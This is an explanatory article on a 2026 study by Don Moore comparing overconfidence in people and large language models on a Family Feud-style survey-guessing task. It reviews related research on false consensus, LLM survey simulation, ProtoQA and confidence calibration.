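# Overconfidence in people and large language models: the Family Feud-style study of 2026

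## The study and what has been made public about it

Overconfidence covers three related errors: overestimating how well one did, overestimating how much better one did than others, and being surer of a belief than is warranted. Psychologists have studied these errors in people for decades. More recently, some researchers have begun to look for them in large language models ("models" for short), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of text and answer written prompts.

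Don Moore, a professor at UC Berkeley's business school, gave people and large language models the same test. The only public source on the study is a Social Science Prediction Platform page, *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, where Moore invites readers to forecast the result. According to its four-sentence abstract, people and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimated their own and others' performance. Moore uses these estimates to derive three measures, which he calls overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, and asks forecasters whether humans or models were more overconfident by these measures.

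The study has the identifier sspp-2026-0049-v1, and Moore is its only listed author. Forecasts were open until 30 November 2026, and no result has turned up since. The page has no posting date, but a copy from 29 October 2026 shows that it was up by then. Moore's use of the past tense (people and models "completed" the task) implies that both groups had finished before forecasting closed, and probably before it began.

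### The game behind the task

*Family Feud* is an American game show that has run, with breaks, since 1976. Two families compete to name the most popular answers to questions that 100 people have answered in a survey. One question from the show asks for something you expect to see on the streets at Christmas time. The answers are hidden on a board in order of popularity, and each is worth one point for every survey respondent who gave it. An answer that only one person gave is not on the board.

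Each round starts with a face-off between one player from each family. The family that wins control takes turns guessing the answers left on the board. After three misses, the other family can steal the points with one correct answer. At the end of the show, two members of the winning family play a bonus round called Fast Money, where each answers the same five questions alone and against the clock. They need a combined 200 points to win the main prize.

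The contestant's job in this game is to predict what other people said, even if it isn't true of Christmas streets. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people said "lights" and 3 said "snowplows" (invented numbers). A contestant who sees only snowplows every December still does better to say "lights".

Moore uses the phrase "in the style of Family Feud" but does not explain how closely the study resembles the show. Fast Money is the part of the show that a person or model could most easily copy alone, but nothing on the page indicates that the study was based on it.

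### The three measures

Take a student who gets 6 questions right on a ten-question quiz, in a class where the average is 5. (These numbers are invented too.)

- Overestimation: she thinks she got 8.
- Overplacement: she thinks she beat the class average by 3 questions, when she beat it by 1.
- Overprecision: she is 95 percent sure that her score was 7, 8 or 9, although claims she makes with that much certainty turn out right only half the time.

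A person can make some of these errors without the others, and can even err in opposite directions at once. In a May 2026 paper, Moore and three co-authors give the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she actually passed. She underestimated her performance and was far too sure of her estimate.

That paper, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), also suggests why Moore would want a study like the one he listed in October. He and his co-authors gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They acknowledged that this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of a single answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of having got it right. They proposed asking respondents to estimate their score on a whole test and then say how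 certain they are of that estimate. They also called on future researchers to distinguish the different forms of overconfidence in models. Moore's October abstract fits that call well, though it does not mention the paper.

### Who Moore is

Moore has worked on overconfidence for much of his career. Michael and colleagues credit a 2008 article by Moore and Paul Healy with dividing overconfidence into three forms, and Behavioral Scientist's *Don A. Moore* lists him as the author of *Perfectly Confident*, a book on the subject. In the Center for Open Science's *Q&A with Researcher Don Moore* (2025), he calls himself "obsessed" with overconfidence.

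The projects he describes there have little to do with chatbots. He and Mitchell Chan looked at published estimates of physical constants and found them too precise, which implies that the physicists were too certain. He and Sandy Campbell found overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. He, Sophia Li and Randall Hale tested the common idea that, by personality, some people are consistently more overconfident than others, and their results did not support it. This last finding affects how to read the October question, because a person who is overconfident on one task may not be on the next, and the same may be true of a model. If so, a single guessing game cannot show which group is more overconfident in general.

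### Why he asked for forecasts

The Social Science Prediction Platform exists to publish questions about studies while withholding the answers. According to its *FAQ*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna of UC Berkeley and Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto lead the platform, and a Berkeley initiative for transparency in the social sciences manages it. A researcher writes a forecasting survey, the platform distributes it to a chosen group or to anyone who wants to answer, and the researcher collects the forecasts.

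The main reason for recording forecasts is hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after hearing a result that we knew it all along. In *Announcing the launch of the Social Science Prediction Platform*, Bogdanoski and Hoeberling argue that recorded forecasts show how surprising a result is, which can protect it from reviewers who would otherwise dismiss it as uninteresting. Scientists judge novelty all the time, but usually after seeing the results, as DellaVigna, Vivalt and Devin Pope point out in a passage in Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms*. If most forecasters expect the models to be more overconfident, but the people turn out to be, nobody could credibly call the result obvious.

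Two features of the Social Science Prediction Platform support this use. It keeps a dated record, so researchers can show that they gathered the forecasts before the results were known, as Hoeberling explains in *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*. It also collects each forecast separately, because the platform's team wanted independent estimates and participants in a prediction market would see one another's guesses before making their own.

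In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined the first 100 projects on the platform, 66 of which had results to compare with the forecasts. The average forecast predicted the results fairly well, although forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the researchers found. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate. More confident forecasters were, if anything, less accurate, so the people making forecasts for Moore's study of overconfidence may be somewhat overconfident themselves.

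Moore's forecasts came too late to improve the study's design, because people and models had already done the task. The forecasts can still be used to measure surprise, which requires only that the forecasters had not seen the results.

### A similar listing from April

Moore had posted an earlier listing on the same subject, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), on 30 April 2026. Its title is almost the same as that of the October listing.

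| | April listing | October listing |
|---|---|---|
| Study identifier | sspp-2026-0010-v1 | sspp-2026-0049-v1 |
| Project code | LMO | UFS |
| Field | Cognitive psychology | Social psychology |
| Tense of the abstract | Future ("will compare") | Past ("completed") |
| Task | Not given | Guessing others' survey responses |
| Measures in the abstract | Overprecision | Overestimation, overplacement, overprecision |
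| Time a forecaster needs | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Closing date for forecasts | 5 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

The April abstract is more specific about how Moore planned to measure certainty. He would ask each respondent for a belief distribution, the probabilities they give to every possible outcome, such as each quiz score from 0 to 10. His main measure was the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance of the distribution's values from their mean. A student who puts all the probability on scores of 7, 8 and 9 is more certain, and has a smaller MAD, than one who spreads it evenly from 3 to 10. Moore counts it as overprecision when a reported distribution has a smaller MAD than the true one.

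The two listings are probably connected. They share an author, have nearly the same title, compare the same two groups, and involve overprecision. But Moore does not say they are connected, and he gives them different project codes without explaining either code. The October study could be the April one, carried out with two more measures, or a second study in a series.

It would be a mistake to fill the gaps in the October abstract with details from April. The April rule compares a belief with a true distribution that has some spread. A group's scores have a spread, but one respondent's score on one test is a single number, so the rule would need some change to apply to it. Different measures of overprecision also can't be assumed to be interchangeable. In *Comparing Measures of Overprecision*, Moore and Hale (2021) examined how closely they relate to one another, with forecasters on the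 same platform.

### What is still missing

The natural place to look for more details is the Open Science Framework (OSF), an online repository where researchers post materials, data and preregistrations, which are dated plans written before a study begins. Moore told the Center for Open Science that each of his studies ordinarily has its own OSF project containing the preregistration and materials, and that his team leans toward making projects public immediately. Web searches turn up no such project for the October study, but one may exist that is still private or has a name that is hard to search for. Forecasters who opened the 15-minute survey may have learned more than the abstract contains.

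As things stand, the public description lacks most of what a reader would need in order to interpret a result:

- Which models took part, and how many times each one did the task. This could decide the answer. On one test by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3 were about equally accurate, yet the first had an average confidence of 50 percent and the second 80 percent.
- How many people took part, how Moore recruited them, and whether they earned anything for accurate guesses or accurate estimates.
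- Which survey questions he used, how many there were, and how hard they were. Difficulty matters because of the hard-easy effect: confidence tends to exceed accuracy on hard tasks and to fall short of it on easy ones.
- Who the "others" were. The word does two jobs in the abstract, once for those whose survey answers the participants guessed and once for those whose performance they estimated, and these need not be the same group. A model's "others" could be people, different models, or further runs of the same model.
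- How Moore asked for certainty. He could have used a percentage, a range of scores or a full belief distribution. A model's tone is no substitute for any of these. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs* a researcher named Cash remarks that models use confident language by design, and suggests simply asking a model how confident it is.
- How he scored the guesses. He could have given credit only for the most popular answer, or points for every answer according to its popularity, as the show does.

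## Guessing what other people answered

In a Family Feud-style task, the right answer is whatever the surveyed people said, so knowing the facts helps only to the extent that other people know them too. If 60 out of 100 people say the capital of Australia is Sydney and only 30 correctly say Canberra (invented numbers), a contestant should guess Sydney.

Psychologists have used guesses about other people to study overconfidence before. In *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (2025), researchers in Istanbul gave young people a social prediction task and looked at overestimation and overplacement.

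### Four things to do with a survey question

If a person or model is asked to "name something people bring to the beach," the simplest thing they can do is name something they would bring, and no answer is wrong.

A researcher might instead ask a language model to play the part of one respondent. A prompt in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tells a model to weigh claims and counterpoints, then choose the one position that best fits a given demographic profile. This is hard to get right because people with the same profile often disagree.

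Predicting the whole spread of answers is another task. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), for example, prompts a model to estimate what percentage of people would give each of four replies to "How important is family in your life?"

A Family Feud contestant only has to guess popular answers. That takes less knowledge than predicting how many people gave each answer, since you can be sure that "towel" will be the most popular without knowing whether 38 people said it or 80. But the contestant has to think of the answers, whereas most opinion surveys supply a list.

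Moore's mention of Family Feud suggests that his participants guessed popular answers, but his abstract would also fit a study that asked for percentages. Evidence about one of these tasks may not apply to the other.

### One guess, three scores

The table below uses invented numbers to show how 100 people might answer the beach question. The last three columns show what each guess would earn under three scoring rules: credit for the top answer only, one point per person who gave the answer, and points by rank, from 4 for the most popular answer down to 1.

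| Guess | People who said it | Top answer only | Points by frequency | Points by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 38 | 1 | 38 | 4 |
| Sunscreen | 27 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Book | 19 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Umbrella | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

A contestant who guesses "sunscreen" gets nothing under the first rule. She gets 27 of a possible 38 points (71 percent) under the second and 3 of 4 (75 percent) under the third.

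The scoring rule also changes how difficult the question looks. If 100 new contestants each guessed what they would bring themselves, and their choices split the same way as the survey, they would average 38 percent of the maximum score when only the top answer counts, 73 percent when points depend on an answer's frequency, and 72 percent when points depend on its rank.

If these contestants expect to score 55 percent on average, they overestimate themselves under the first rule and underestimate themselves under the other two, even though their guesses are the same. Contestants who know the rule can adjust for it, but perhaps not by enough. Because of the hard-easy effect, both groups could look more overconfident under a strict rule than under a generous one.

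The survey results also depend on chance, since a different 100 people would have answered a little differently. If 38 percent of the population would say "towel" and 27 percent "sunscreen", sunscreen would beat towel in 7 or 8 percent of surveys of this size. Books and umbrellas would swap ranks more than a quarter of the time. Scoring answers by frequency reduces this problem, because nearly tied answers earn nearly the same score.

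### People start from their own answer

Few people have seen survey results about what others pack in a beach bag, but they know what they would pack and tend to assume that others are like them. As a result, people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect.

In the classic demonstration, reported in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student decided privately, then estimated what percentage of others would agree. Sixty percent of the students agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated 62 percent, and those who refused estimated 33 percent.

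So the students who wore the sign were almost exactly right. With "Eat at Joe's" they guessed that 61 percent had agreed, which was too low, since 70 percent had. The effect is a gap between two groups' estimates, and it doesn't require everyone to exaggerate how common their own choice is.

The same gap shows up in everyday matters such as grocery shopping. In an example from the blog Data Colada, 42 percent of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers thought 69 percent of others had bought it, and non-buyers thought 29 percent had.

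The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that using your own answer to guess other people's need not be a mistake, because your answer is a sample of one, which is better than no sample. Dawes (1999) points out that inferring a general rate from one case is legitimate, yet researchers call it false consensus when that case is oneself.

A single observation can change an estimate considerably. Suppose a student has no idea how many people would wear the sign, so she considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. If she agrees to wear it, she has observed one person agreeing. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, her best estimate becomes (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two-thirds. A student who starts from the same ignorance and refuses should estimate one-third. Both students reason correctly, yet their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, which is more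 than the 29-point gap in the sandwich board experiment.

But students know something about other students, and the more they know, the less their own choice should affect their guesses. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether people project their own answers onto others more than they should. They had 122 Brown University undergraduates agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory, then estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each. If the students had projected by the right amount, their errors would have been uncorrelated with their own answers. Instead, they tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they agreed with themselves. The average correlation between students' answers and their errors was small (0.16) but statistically reliable.

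Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this detectably reduced the bias. In a later experiment, it persisted even when participants learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same response.

Dawes's argument justifies some projection, but Krueger and Clement's results show that people project too much. In a guessing game, projection helps typical people and hurts unusual ones. Someone who would bring a towel guesses "towel" and wins, while someone who would bring an umbrella may feel just as sure that "umbrella" is a popular answer, but gets 16 points for it.

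### How many of 100 students would say this word?

A word-association task resembles the numerical side of Family Feud. People see a pair of words, such as LOST and FOUND, and estimate how many of 100 college students would respond to the first word with the second. Buchanan and Maxwell, in *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?*, compared people's judgments of word pairs with those of language models. The title refers to the finding that poor performers overrate themselves the most.

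On a graph with the true number on the horizontal axis and the estimate on the vertical, perfect estimates would form a line that starts at zero and rises one for one. According to *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?*, people's line started too high and rose too slowly. For example, they might say 40 for a response that 2 students gave and 65 for one that 60 gave (invented numbers). The models' line started even higher and was flat or sloped slightly downward, so their estimates barely tracked the real differences between word pairs.

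These models were BERT and its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which date from 2018 and 2019. They fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation. Buchanan and Maxwell rescaled the probabilities that the models assigned to words, rather than using estimates stated by the models, so the height of the models' line may partly reflect the rescaling. The result is poor evidence about what a current model would do.

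Guessing that too many students would say FOUND is an error about the students, so it is not evidence of overestimation in Moore's sense, which is an error about one's own score.

### Models start from other people's text

A language model has no experience of packing a beach bag, but it has learned from text by a great many people, which may include packing lists, travel blogs and published surveys. That text could give it a better starting point than one person's own experience, at least for guessing the answers of people who write a lot online.

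Models can still show false consensus. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four models, all now more than two years old, the hypothetical stories from Ross and colleagues' questionnaire, such as a choice between writing a term paper alone or in a group. They told each model which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories, though generally less strongly than people do. In the term paper story, the assigned choice shifted Claude 3's estimate by 20 percentage points and GPT-4's by 0.3. The corresponding gap among Ross's students was about 21 points.

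The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They asked sixteen models what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question, and compared the estimates with real results. They express accuracy as a number of respondents, so a model is worth 20 respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a survey of 20 random people.

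The unit comes from a standard formula for the expected squared error when you ask *n* random people. Added up over all the answers, this error is *V*/*n*, where *V* is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For the beach question, *V* is 1 − (0.38² + 0.27² + 0.19² + 0.16²), or about 0.72. To find a model's worth, Bang and colleagues divide the average *V* of a set of questions by the model's average squared error on them.

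On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' guesses were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. Guessing equal shares for every answer was worth 4, so the weakest models had learned little that helped with this task. On 250 questions from polls held after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49.

On the beach question, a survey of 23 people would typically miss each answer's share by about 9 percentage points, and a survey of 49 by about 6. "Towel" leads "sunscreen" by 11 points, so a model with accuracy in this range would usually pick the right favorite but could easily miss it.

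Accuracy varied a lot between questions and between surveys. The best model was worth 23 respondents on average on the older questions. It did better than that on three out of four of them, but the worst tenth produced half of its squared error. On surveys of populations with less presence online, such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents. To be well calibrated, a model would have to assign lower confidence to its answers on the questions it is likely to get badly wrong.

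Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second best was off in the same direction 93 percent of the time. All sixteen together were about as informative as 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. If Moore tested a dozen models, he would have had far fewer than a dozen independent pieces of evidence about models in general.

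### Are models better at this than people?

Bang and colleagues' study had no human guessers, so its figures don't show how well people can guess what others answered. The respondents in its unit of measurement gave their own answers, and a person trying to guess the percentages may do much better than one of them.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues directly compared GPT-4 with human forecasters on a related task. GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments, each effect being the difference between groups who saw different materials, such as two versions of a message. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as the human forecasters' predictions. This task differs from guessing what other people answered, because someone can predict how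 a message will shift opinion without knowing how many people held that opinion to begin with.

The 2025 paper *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* compared language models with random forests, a statistical method that learns patterns from existing survey data.

*LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that random forests slightly outperformed language models, but the random forests were trained on large datasets, while the language models needed no survey data.

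Family Feud reveals its answers during play, which might help models more than people. When Bang and colleagues put the real results of ten other questions from the same poll into the prompt, the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's guesses rose from 31 respondents to 45. Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting their own answers onto others too much even after seeing the true figures. The two studies measured different things, so they only suggest this difference.

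### Too little variety

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents often complain that the models' answers are too alike. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, a researcher named Anthis lists reduced variety as one way models fall short as substitutes for people.

Before assigning choices, Choi and colleagues let each model choose for itself while playing 40 different students. GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 2 each chose the individual term paper all 40 times. Of the 80 real students who read the same story for Ross and colleagues, 16 preferred the group paper. Choi and colleagues had turned off the random variation in the models' output, which accounts for some of the uniformity, but changing the characters' names, genders and cultures had almost no effect on the choices.

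Newer work is more encouraging. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 moral scenarios and on survey questions about family and gender roles from 32 countries, and found that simple prompt changes made it easier to capture the full range of human answers. Asking a model for percentages directly, as Bang and colleagues did, also avoids having to build a distribution from individual role-played answers.

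Giving the same answer every time can be an advantage in a guessing game. A model that always answers "towel" imitates 100 beachgoers badly, but it gets the maximum score under all three rules. The uniformity is a problem for anyone who counts repeated runs as separate participants, because fifty runs that all produce "towel" are closer to one participant than to fifty.

### ProtoQA, an earlier Family Feud test

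In *ProtoQA*, Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) turned Family Feud into a test for language models. They collected 9,762 of the show's questions from two fan websites for training. For evaluation, they wrote new questions, asked 100 people in the United States each one, and grouped the answers by meaning. When they asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 answers involved washing and 30 involved breakfast.

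A model produced a ranked list of answers and earned points for each one according to how many people had given it. Boratko and colleagues reported scores as a percentage of the maximum. On the first answer in the list, GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, scored 6 percent. After training on the show's questions, it scored 36 percent, compared with 78 percent for humans.

To get that human score, the researchers asked 30 more people to answer each question for themselves, then ranked the answers by how often they came up. In effect, they compared GPT-2 with a second small survey rather than with a typical contestant, who would probably do worse guessing alone.

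The scores also depended on how strictly the researchers matched answers. The figures above count synonyms as correct. The trained GPT-2 scored 29 percent when an answer had to match a survey response word for word, and 55 percent under the loosest method. The human score rose only from 78 to 81 percent. Any study with free-text answers has to choose a matching method, and that choice can change the measured gap between people and models.

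Newer ProtoQA scores are hard to find. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) tested LLaMA 2, but only on the development questions, because the test answers aren't public. In *Every Answer Matters* (2024), Cheng, Boratko and colleagues built a similar task that compares the whole spread of a model's answers with that of 100 human answers. On their measure, where zero means a perfect match, GPT-4 scored 0.66 and a panel of 30 people scored 0.06. They also found that a ProtoQA score barely changes when the percentages are wrong, if the answers are in the right order. These results don't show how a model from late 2026 would do.

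### Had the models seen the questions?

If Moore used questions from the show, the models' training data may have included them and their answers. The fan sites have been public for years, and Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, offers 8,781 of the ProtoQA training questions for download, with the number of people who gave each answer. This makes exposure plausible, but it doesn't prove that any particular model was trained on the questions or can reproduce them. Boratko and colleagues wrote new test questions to rule out such exposure.

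Bang and colleagues found a possible sign of memorization in ordinary surveys. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and widely cited American survey, compared with between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programs.

People may also remember questions from the show, but they are unlikely to remember thousands of them. A model that had memorized the answers would score higher, and it would seem to overestimate itself less unless its estimates of its own score rose too. A model with web access could look the answers up.

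New questions with fresh survey answers would avoid most of this. They would also help the human participants, because some of the show's surveys are decades old and a person who correctly guesses what people say today could lose points.

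## Overestimation: believing one did better than one did

Researchers measure overestimation by subtracting a respondent's actual score from the score she thinks she got. A negative result means she underestimated her score.

She may give her estimate as a belief distribution instead of a single number. The researcher then multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results to get her estimated score. In an invented example, she gives a 50 percent chance to a score of 7, 30 percent to 8 and 20 percent to 4. Her estimated score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4, or 6.7, so if she got 6, she overestimated by 0.7. If she had named only her most likely score, 7, she would have overestimated by 1.

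Averages can hide large errors. If half of a class overestimates by 3 points and the other half underestimates by 3, the average overestimation is zero, even though every student was wrong by 3.

### Why one answer is not enough

Most research on overestimation in people has instead measured item confidence, the stated probability that one particular answer is correct. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy report that about 64 percent of empirical studies of overconfidence looked at overestimation, and that roughly 74 percent of those used this measure. In a well-known example, participants choose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then say how likely their answer is to be right, from 50 to 100 percent. On average, people's confidence on such questions exceeds their accuracy.

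Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in each of ten answers and gets seven right. She has overestimated her performance, because her confidence implies a score of nine. She has also been too sure of her individual answers, which is overprecision. The 20-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy is evidence of both, and we can't distinguish them from her answers alone.

To separate them, a researcher would need people who are too sure that they did badly. The absinthe question can't produce such people, because anyone who is sure that "precious stone" is wrong must be equally sure that "liqueur" is right, and would change her answer.

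When people estimate their total score, they can be too sure of an estimate that isn't too high. For example, on an exam with a pass mark of 5, a student who scored 6 might be nearly certain that she scored 3 or 4 and therefore failed (invented numbers). She is overprecise, but she underestimates her score by about 2.5 points. A classmate could make the opposite errors, guessing too high while admitting that he might be far off.

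Adding up a student's confidence in each answer gives her expected score, but it doesn't show how sure she is of that score. Ten answers at 70 percent each imply an expected score of 7. With those same confidences, she should expect to land within a point or two of 7 if the questions are unrelated, but to score either 10 or 0 if all ten depend on one formula that she may have misremembered.

The two methods can also produce different results for the same people. Moore and Healy note that earlier researchers found more overconfidence when they asked people how likely each answer was to be right than when they asked how many answers were right.

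### A sensible estimate can still be wrong on average

Moore and Healy propose that people overestimate how well they did because they don't know exactly how they did, which is a simpler explanation than vanity. A student begins a quiz expecting a certain score, and taking the quiz gives her a gut feeling about how it went. The feeling is informative but imperfect, so her best estimate lies between the score she expected and the score the feeling suggests.

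In their model, a score is the sum of two parts: the average score on the quiz, which is high when the quiz is easy, and the student's own luck or skill compared with other people. Before the quiz, she is uncertain about both. Her gut feeling equals her true score plus some random noise. If all of these quantities follow normal distributions (bell curves), Bayes's rule gives her best estimate:

estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × gut feeling

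The weight *w* is *N* / (*Q* + *P* + *N*), where *Q* is the variance of her beliefs about the quiz average, *P* is the variance due to the person, and *N* is the variance of the noise. So *w* is the share of the variation in gut feelings that comes from noise. The noisier the feeling, the more she should rely on what she expected beforehand.

As an invented example, suppose students expected a score of 5, and the variances are 4 for the quiz, 2 for the person and 2 for the noise. The weight on their prior expectation is then 2/8, or a quarter. Gut feelings are right on average in this model, so students who scored 2 have an average gut feeling of 2. Their average estimate is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2, or 2.75, so they overestimate their score by 0.75 on average. Students who scored 9 estimate 8 on average, so they underestimate theirs by 1.

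Each student in this example makes the best estimate she can from what she knows, so neither vanity nor poor reasoning explains the error. It appears only when a researcher who knows the true scores groups the students by them. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a working paper by Healy and Moore on the same experiment, therefore describes such errors as statistical biases that are not necessarily behavioral.

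The pattern holds on average, but individuals can depart from it. A student who scored 8 on an easy quiz but felt as if she had scored 9.5 would estimate 8.4, and so would overestimate her score.

This is the hard-easy effect, except that "hard" means harder than the person expected. A student who expected 9 and scored 7 would estimate 7.5 on average, so she would overestimate her score even on a quiz that many people would call easy. People and language models may have different expectations for the same test, which could affect which group overestimates more, even if both use their information equally well.

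### A slip in the printed formula

The 2008 article prints a different weight for a person's estimate of her own score. In the letters used above, this weight is (*P* + *N*) / (*Q* + *P* + *N*), or 4/8 in the example. With that weight, students who scored 2 would estimate 3.5, and students who scored 9 would estimate 7.

Setting the noise to zero shows that the printed weight can't be right. A student whose gut feeling contains no error knows her score, so her prior expectation should have zero weight. The printed formula instead gives it a weight of 2/6, so a student who knows that she scored 2 would estimate 3. Later in the article, Moore and Healy write that someone who observes her score without error will estimate exactly that score.

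The working paper gives the correct weight, *N* / (*Q* + *P* + *N*), for a student's estimate of her own score. It correctly uses the other expression for her estimate of the quiz average, because her personal luck is a source of error when she judges how hard the quiz was for everyone. The slip changes the size of the predicted errors but not their direction, since either weight puts the estimate between the prior expectation and the true score.

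### Eighteen quizzes

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. The order was random, except that every block of three quizzes contained one of each difficulty, so students couldn't easily tell which quiz was next.

Before each quiz, and again afterward but before seeing the answers, students gave the probability of every score from 0 to 10 by dragging eleven bars on a screen. (They did the same for another person's score.) Moore and Healy paid them for accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule:

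payment = $1 + 2 × (probability given to the actual score) − (sum of all the squared probabilities)

A student who put 100 percent on the right score earned $2, and one who put 100 percent on a wrong score earned nothing. Splitting the probability evenly between two scores, one of them right, paid $1.50. A student's expected payment falls by the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities she believes and those she reports, so she expects to earn the most by reporting her true beliefs.

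The one obvious way to cheat was to answer everything wrong on purpose and predict a score of zero. But students also earned up to $25 per quiz for ranking well against others. According to Healy and Moore, normal play was worth about $14.57 per round and deliberate failure about $6.54. Only 11 of the 492 easy quizzes ended in a score of 0 or 1, so few students can have cheated this way on them.

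These are the average results after the quiz:

| Quiz difficulty | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

The errors are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small, and students knew fairly well how they had done. Before the quizzes, they expected an average score of 5.36. Afterward, their estimates moved most of the way from that expectation to the true score, falling 17 percent short after a hard quiz and 6 percent short after an easy one. In a regression predicting students' estimates, the coefficient was 0.86 for the actual score and 0.08 for the prior expectation.

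Moore and Healy's explanation for a related feature of their data plausibly accounts for the difference between 17 and 6 percent. People usually know whether they have named the capital of the United States correctly, but they are less likely to know whether they are right about the best-selling album of all time. Gut feelings are therefore noisier on hard quizzes, which should lead people to rely more on their prior expectations.

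The limits of the scale probably contributed too. The most common score on hard quizzes was 0, and a student who scored 0 can't underestimate their score, so any doubt about it counts as overestimation. The most common score on easy quizzes was 10, where any doubt counts as underestimation. Healy and Moore accept that this could explain part of the pattern, but they point to similar results on tasks with no highest or lowest score.

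Timing mattered much more than any of this. Before the hard quizzes, students expected to score about 5.6, so they overestimated by almost 5 points. Taking the quiz removed most of that error. Studies can therefore produce very different figures with the same people and questions, depending on whether participants estimate their scores before or after the quiz.

Students saw the correct answers after every quiz, but their estimates did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds. The theory predicts this, because a person who already makes good use of imperfect information has little room to improve.

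### Other explanations of the hard-easy effect

Moore and Healy's theory is one of several statistical explanations. The simplest of these does not assume that people have a prior expectation. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through a person's noisy sense of how well she is doing. To use invented numbers, if harder questions cut accuracy from 80 to 40 percent, confidence might fall only from 75 to 55 percent, turning underconfidence into overconfidence. Michael and colleagues consider this kind of regression to the mean the most parsimonious explanation.

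In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer and two co-authors argued instead that people's judgments work well in familiar surroundings, and that overestimation appears because researchers select unusual questions. Someone who assumes that a country's largest city is its capital will often be right, but not on a quiz made up of exceptions. Their remedy was to draw questions at random from a topic people know, and overestimation does tend to shrink when researchers do this. Moore and Healy reply that their own theory also predicts this, because a random draw includes some very easy questions, on which people underestimate themselves, and because people know more about how well they did on familiar material.

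The remaining possible explanation is that people overestimate themselves because they like to feel competent. Moore and Healy accept that motives affect confidence, and that their theory can't explain some of the evidence, such as the finding that predictions become more modest as a task draws near and when the task is real rather than hypothetical. But a wish to feel competent doesn't explain well why people underestimate themselves on easy quizzes.

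Language models offer a useful test of this idea because they may be less subject to such motives. If models show a hard-easy effect anyway, vanity can't be necessary for it. But companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if people prefer confident answers, this training may raise the models' stated confidence.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues found that their 11 models averaged 88 percent confidence and 79 percent accuracy. The questions ranged from science trivia to law school admission puzzles, which differ in much more than difficulty, so they designed a new test, LifeEval, to vary only difficulty.

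Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses how old the person will be at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. It should be obvious that the 1-year version is hard and that a guess about a man who has already reached 80 will probably be within 20 years.

The researchers used American life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age, to calculate the true probability that a model's guess was right. They added up the chances for all the ages within the allowed distance of the guess. Even the best possible guesses would have been right only 56.8 percent of the time on average.

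On the 1-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. On the 20-year questions, their average confidence was 80.5 percent, while the true probability was 92.0 percent. Every question had the same subject and format, so a selection of trick questions can't explain why the models were overconfident on the first set and underconfident on the second.

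The averages hide a large difference between the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the six ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |

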